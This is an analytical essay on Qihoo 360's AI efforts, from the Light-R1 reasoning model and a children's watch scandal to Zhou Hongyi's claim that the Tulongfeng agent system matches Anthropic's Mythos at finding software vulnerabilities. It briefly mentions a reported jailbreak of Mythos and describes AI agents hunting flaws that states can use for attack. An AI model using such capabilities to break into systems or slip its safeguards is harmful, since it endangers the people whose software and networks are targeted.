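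The three-way comparison by size comes from the best AI research that 360 has published. In *Light-R1*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason at length before answering, using only public data and models. They started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and trained it on about 76,000 mathematics problems, then on the 3,000 hardest. Next, they trained it to prefer right answers by showing it pairs of right and wrong ones. Finally, they merged several versions of the resulting model.

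The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 16.6 to 76.6 percent on the 2024 edition and from 13.6 to 64.6 percent on the 2025 edition. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, which also started from Qwen, had scored 72.6 and 54.9 percent on the same two editions. The team put the training cost at about $1,000 and released the models, data and code. It also checked its training data for questions from the tests, which makes the scores more believable.

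The low price leaves out work that other companies had already paid for. Alibaba had built the starting model, and DeepSeek-R1 had written the worked solutions that the new model learned from. The model also lost some breadth, as its score on a set of science questions fell from 64.3 to 60.6 after the training on the hardest problems. Still, Wen and colleagues showed skill at improving someone else's model. Their paper appeared in the industry track of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, and *Beyond Prompt Count* (2026) was among the papers still citing it in September 2026.

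### The children's watch

In August 2024 a parent in Henan asked a 360 children's watch whether Chinese people were the smartest in the world. According to RADII's *Tech Firm Qihoo 360 Faces Scandal Over Smartwatch’s Racist “AI Hallucination”*, the answer described Chinese people as having small eyes, noses and eyebrows, suggested that China's Four Great Inventions might be fabricated, and credited Westerners with all of today's technology.

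Angry users filled the comments under Zhou's posts with demands for an apology. He apologised and said the watch ran old software from May 2022, which retrieved text from public websites instead of using AI to answer. 360 took the watch off the market until it could update the software.

RADII objected that 360 had advertised the watch's AI chatbot, AI drawing and AI cartoons. If the watch was only copying from the web, as Zhou said, that advertising was misleading. Zhou also said that even the latest AI can't avoid hallucinations, which is true but irrelevant if the watch was only copying.

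The software was older than Zhinao, so the case isn't evidence about Zhinao's quality. It is evidence that 360 was careless with its products, because the company left software two years out of date on a device for children. It also shows a weakness in Zhou's plan to use search to correct models, since a search engine can only correct a model if the pages it finds are reliable.

### From models to agents

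At the end of May 2023, Zhou told reporters that 360 would take its research on large models to the limit. He said a company that failed to master the core technology would have no real uses for it and would be eliminated by the industry.

By August 2024, 360 was relying on other companies' models. 钛媒体's *360宣布将智谱AI等15家大模型内置进360“AI助手”* (2024) reports that 360 had built models from 15 outside developers into its AI assistant. The developers included Baidu, iFlytek and MiniMax, whose models had all beaten Zhinao in the SuperCLUE test. 360 contributed its users, whom it could reach through its security software, browser, search engine and devices.

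Zhou gave his reasons that November. He told 任 and 杨 (2024), in *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路*, that large models would develop along two routes, one towards ever larger models and the other towards specialised models for particular uses. He argued that the second suited China better because the country was short of advanced chips and data. In a 2025 talk reported by 环球网, he called the work on base models the first half of the contest. He said the second half was starting that year and that agents would connect models to the actual work of a business.

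His other motive was fear for his own industry. In 钛媒体's *周鸿祎一小时密集输出* (2026), he predicts that large-model makers will mercilessly kill off traditional security companies. In August 2026, according to DoNews, he announced an "All in Agent" strategy to 360's staff. Two months later, when he ruled out competing in base models, he told 钛媒体 that 360 didn't have to stand out but had to survive the wave.

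This makes sense as a business decision. 360's profit is far too small to compete with Alibaba or Tencent in training base models. Zhou also thinks that Chinese open models are now good enough to run agents. If he is right, 360 would gain little by spending heavily on another. He was making this argument before Zhinao fell behind, saying on the day he launched Zhinao 4.0 that the winners would be those who combined AI with specific business uses.

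This is still a retreat from Zhou's position in 2023, when he said that companies without the core technology would not survive. 360 now plans to stay in business without competing in it. He could reply that Light-R1 shows 360 has mastered the part that matters, adapting a model to a job. That would be reasonable, but it is a much smaller ambition than the one he announced.

### Does a weak chatbot make Zhou a poor judge of risk?

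A weak chatbot wouldn't in itself discredit Zhou's warnings. Training a good chatbot and working out how an attacker might abuse one take different skills, and 360 has far more experience of the second. Its researchers have also worked with reinforcement learning, the process that Zhou blames for loss of control. Wen and colleagues used it to train a 14-billion-parameter model. When they inspected the problems that the model never solved, more than half had answers that were wrong or that the scoring program couldn't check, so they removed them. People who have done this work know at first hand how easily a reward can go wrong, though this was a modest model solving mathematics problems, not an agent acting freely on a network.

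360 cannot see inside the strongest models. Zhou admitted to 钛媒体 that he could only infer what was happening at the American companies from news reports, papers and 360's own experiments. He is better placed to describe what an agent does inside an office network, because 360 can install one and watch it.

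## Has 360 built a Chinese Mythos, as Zhou says?

Zhou's boldest product claim is in cybersecurity, the field 360 knows best. On 24 June 2026 he presented Tulongfeng, an agent system that looks for vulnerabilities, and said it was as capable as Mythos. Tulongfeng is probably useful, and Microsoft's records support part of 360's account, but there is much less evidence that it matches Mythos.

### What Mythos is

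Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that, according to the company, some of the model's cybersecurity skills emerged from general improvements, not deliberate training. Its best-known finds are old flaws that experts had missed. *让Agent挖漏洞* (李, 2026) mentions a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in all.

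A tool that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access so that they can find and fix flaws in their own software first. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that more than 40 organisations took part at the start, none of them Chinese. In June, according to Quartz, the US government ordered Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline for all users, citing a possible jailbreak, or way around a model's safeguards.

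### The speech of 24 June

Zhou told a security conference in Beijing that the jailbreak was only the official reason. In Sina's transcript, *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026), he says that Washington wanted a monopoly on a new strategic weapon, and calls Mythos the "cyber nuclear weapon" of the AI era. He also gives the speed and cost multipliers he repeated in September. For cost, he cites unnamed "relevant estimates" that Mythos can find a valuable flaw for less than $1,000 of computing.

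He then warned that China faced a second period of "one-way transparency". In the first, foreign hacking groups were inside Chinese networks and China could not see them, a problem Zhou says 360 spent 20 years solving. In the second, foreigners with Mythos could find vulnerabilities in Chinese systems in bulk, while Chinese companies could not even try the model.

This worry is reasonable but too broad. When a Glasswing member fixes a flaw in Windows or FFmpeg, Chinese users who install the update are protected too. The danger is greater for software that hardly anyone outside China uses, because no Glasswing member has much reason to check it.

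Zhou's answer was a set of products from 360. Tulongfeng would find the flaws, and a companion system, Yitianzhen, would monitor networks, assess alarms and respond to attacks automatically. He also launched an alliance, 磐石之盾 (roughly "Bedrock Shield"), to let important Chinese technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure use both systems first. Caijing's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业，“旧药方”失灵，中国必须拥有自己的Mythos应对新风险* (2026) names ten early members, including the chipmaker Phytium and the operating-system maker Kylin.

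360's alliance restricts access much as Glasswing does. Gartner's *第一时间解读:360公司推出针对Claude Mythos的回应性产品,引发在华企业非对称AI风险* (Chen, Zhao and Yu, 2026) warns technology chiefs in China of a "double exclusion" trap, because 360 offers its tool only to an elite group of domestic partners. *Chinese Cyber Firm Claims New AI Tool Rivals Anthropic's Mythos* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes access from abroad as unclear.

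Zhou also argued that China needs a deterrent. He said there has never been a real nuclear war because both sides had the weapons, and he thought the same applied to cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* compares this rhetoric to that of the Cold War. By this logic, Zhou has a second motive, besides sales, to announce that 360 has caught up, since a deterrent works only if the other side believes in it. It is also hard to prove that you have such a deterrent without weakening it, because the software's maker can fix any flaw you reveal.

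### A team instead of a genius

Zhou does not claim that China has a model as good as Mythos. He put the gap in basic ability between Chinese and American models at 20 to 30 percent, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He said China could not wait for its models to catch up, and compared the American approach to raising a genius hacker and 360's to organising a professional team.

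The team consists of specialised agents. Some decide which parts of a program are most at risk and others look for flaws there, according to CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026). The system then tests whether each suspected flaw is real, and afterwards reviews its own performance to improve. 李 says 360 has reported 250,000 vulnerabilities to regulators over the years and holds 38 billion samples from attacks. 360 used some of its data to train a specialised security model and built some into the agents.

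Splitting the work among many agents is a sensible way to get more out of a weaker model, because much of finding flaws is patient searching. It is less clear whether coordinating agents can make up for a model's lack of insight when a flaw depends on an unusual chain of reasoning.

Zhou's own numbers don't quite show equality either. According to 李, 360 estimates that an 80-point model can perform at 90 with tools, knowledge and a well-designed workflow. The scale is only illustrative, but if the best American model is worth 100, 90 still falls short. Anthropic's partners can also organise Mythos into a team. The comparison that favours 360 sets its whole system against an American model working alone, but a serious American user wouldn't have to use the model that way.

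CBINEWS reports that Zhou said Tulongfeng surpasses Mythos in some respects, but it doesn't specify which. Jie Tang, the founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, was more cautious, estimating that a Chinese model in Mythos's class would arrive before the first quarter of 2027, according to The Decoder. Both could be right, because Tang was talking about a model and Zhou about a system built around one.

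### Benincasa's assessment

The most careful outside assessment predates the launch. In an April 2026 post on the research blog Natto Thoughts, Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese cybersecurity at ETH Zurich, analysed 360's recent announcements. 360 was then describing a "Multi-Agent Collaborative Vulnerability Discovery System", apparently a forerunner or early version of Tulongfeng.

360 said the system had found close to 1,000 vulnerabilities, more than 50 of them highly severe, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. The company also said the system had helped find about half of the flaws its team identified at the Tianfu Cup, a major Chinese hacking contest, which 360 won. The win is good evidence of the team's skill, but it came from people and AI working together.

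Benincasa thought the capability was significant but did not think it matched the reasoning that Anthropic described for Mythos. He thought it was closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of vulnerability research but is not a fully autonomous agent. In Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos*, he said the underlying technology is maturing, even if 360 has overstated some claims.

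Benincasa based this expert assessment on company announcements and did not test the system. 360 may also have improved it by June, when the company described a process that runs by itself from the first search to the final test. If that description is accurate, Tulongfeng now does more than Benincasa's comparison with Big Sleep suggests.

Benincasa was less concerned with the technical ranking than with Chinese law, which requires researchers to report vulnerabilities to government agencies before disclosing them. The agencies can then use the flaws to break into systems. Reuters reported that Zhou presented AI that finds vulnerabilities as a strategic asset for attack as well as defence. A system somewhat weaker than Mythos could therefore still matter a great deal to the people whose software it searches.

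### What Microsoft's records show

Microsoft confirms flaws in its own products and thanks the people who report them, so its records can be used to check 360's claims. At the June launch, Zhou said that Tulongfeng had found a five-year-old flaw in Windows, an eight-year-old one in Office and a ten-year-old one in Excel, and that Microsoft had recognised all three. The first two appear to be flaws that 360 had already credited to its AI in the spring.

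The Office claim is fairly well supported. Microsoft's *MSRC_CVE-2026-32190* (2026), the security notice for that flaw, rates it critical. In it, Microsoft thanks an anonymous finder as well as Li Shuang, willJ and Guang Gong of the "Vulnerability Research Institute". The notice doesn't mention 360, but Gong became known as a researcher there, so the discovery is probably the company's work. Microsoft doesn't say whether AI was involved, so the only evidence that 360's agent found the flaw within minutes is the company's own statement.

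The Windows claim is more doubtful. SecurityWeek pointed out that Microsoft credits this flaw to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. In the 11 March version of its notice, *MSRC_CVE-2026-24293* (2026), Microsoft thanks a researcher at DEVCORE, another at Enki WhiteHat and a colleague, and someone called "B1aN", with no employer listed.

Microsoft has since changed the credits. PremierePC's *CVE-2026-24293* (2026), an alert from an American computer-support firm, records that Microsoft updated an acknowledgement on 29 May but doesn't describe the change. Microsoft may have added 360 then, or B1aN may work for 360, but neither is established.

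360's claim could be true even though other people were credited with finding the flaw, because separate teams often find the same one. But if several other researchers found it at about the same time, finding it is weak evidence that Tulongfeng has a rare ability.

### From 3,432 flaws to more than 10,000

360's totals have grown quickly. Zhou gave the latest figures at a forum in Tianjin on 2 September, ten weeks after the launch, according to company publicity on Caijing's website.

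| 2026 | Vulnerabilities 360 says it found | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | close to 1,000 | not given | – |
| June | 3,432 | 105 | 3.1% |
| September | more than 10,000 | 212 | at most 2.1% |

The confirmed figures may not measure the same thing. In June the company said regulators had confirmed 105 flaws, and in September it said an unnamed authority had verified 212. The claim also became stronger as it was repeated. Caijing's launch text says China's national vulnerability database rated several of the flaws as high-risk, whereas CBINEWS says regulators confirmed all 105 as high-risk.

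The other 97 or 98 percent aren't necessarily false. Confirmation takes time, because 360 has to report a flaw and somebody else has to reproduce it. Confirmations therefore trail discoveries, and the confirmed share falls when discoveries speed up. September's 212 confirmations are about 6 percent of the 3,432 flaws that 360 had found by June.

Still, nobody outside 360 can say what the remaining thousands contain. They could include trivial bugs, duplicates and false alarms. 360 says that Tulongfeng tests every flaw to confirm it, but that means 360's software is checking its own findings. A large total by itself may show only that 360 searched a lot of software. It would help to know how many flaws 360 has submitted and how many the authorities or software makers have rejected.

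Reuters said it could not independently verify the figures, and TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"* carried a similar caution. The Decoder wrote that Zhou's claims could not be verified without independent tests. Even CBINEWS, which mostly follows 360's account, ends by saying that such systems still have to be proven in real attack and defence. None of these outlets accused 360 of inventing its numbers. No independent test of Tulongfeng seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

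### Is Mythos any easier to check?

In June, the Chinese commentary outlet Hangtongshe acknowledged that the only data on Tulongfeng were official, but fairly objected that nobody could prove Anthropic's claims about Mythos either. Anthropic had also announced thousands of flaws while showing the public very few. Critics cited by SecurityWeek observed that only a few dozen publicly catalogued vulnerabilities were credited to Anthropic, and just one to Glasswing. A sceptic who dismisses Tulongfeng because only a small share of its reported flaws has been confirmed would have to dismiss the early claims for Mythos as well.

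But outsiders have used Mythos and reported the results. Mozilla said Mythos had helped it find more than 270 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Mozilla is well placed to judge, because it knows the code and has to fix the flaws. The security company Palo Alto Networks also reported a significant boost. The April result came from another outsider, the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell.

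This evidence has limits. Anthropic chose who could use the model, and the institute's test measures how well an AI breaks into a network, which is a different skill from searching code for unknown flaws. None of the evidence verifies Anthropic's full count, but it shows that people outside Anthropic found the model unusually capable. Nobody outside 360 has published anything comparable about Tulongfeng.

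360 could close much of this gap without giving its system to foreigners. Kylin, a member of 360's alliance, makes an operating system. It could report how many real flaws Tulongfeng had found in its code and how many of those Kylin's engineers had missed. That would be the closest equivalent to Mozilla's report. The companies could withhold the details until they had repaired the flaws.

Zhou would also have to say which Mythos he means. The preview version from April found the old flaws he described in his speech, but he also discussed Mythos 5, which he called Anthropic's strongest internal version. Matching the preview would be a smaller achievement than matching Mythos 5. The standard has also risen since then, as OpenAI's results on the institute's hardest range showed in December.

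### Which model does Tulongfeng run on?

360's public accounts of Tulongfeng don't clearly answer this. In July, Li said 360 took the agent approach because Chinese open base models still trailed Anthropic's and the company could not wait for them to catch up. This suggests that Tulongfeng uses a Chinese open model or something built on one. In September, however, the publicity on Caijing's website attributed 360's security products to a swarm of agents and a "self-developed" security base model.

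These accounts may be compatible. 360 could have trained another company's open model further on security data and called the result its own. Its researchers built Light-R1 in a similar way, starting from an Alibaba model. That explanation would also fit Zhou's decision in October not to compete in general base models, though "self-developed" would then overstate how much of the model was 360's own work.

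The answer affects how much credit 360 deserves for Tulongfeng's success. If it runs on an open model, a competitor could download the same one, and 360's advantage would lie in its data and agents. If 360 trained the base model itself, that would be surprising given its record with Zhinao. The company could measure the contributions of the model and the agents separately by running the same agents on several models, and the same model with and without the agents, on software whose flaws the testers already know. These tests would also show whether good organisation makes up for a gap of 20 to 30 percent.
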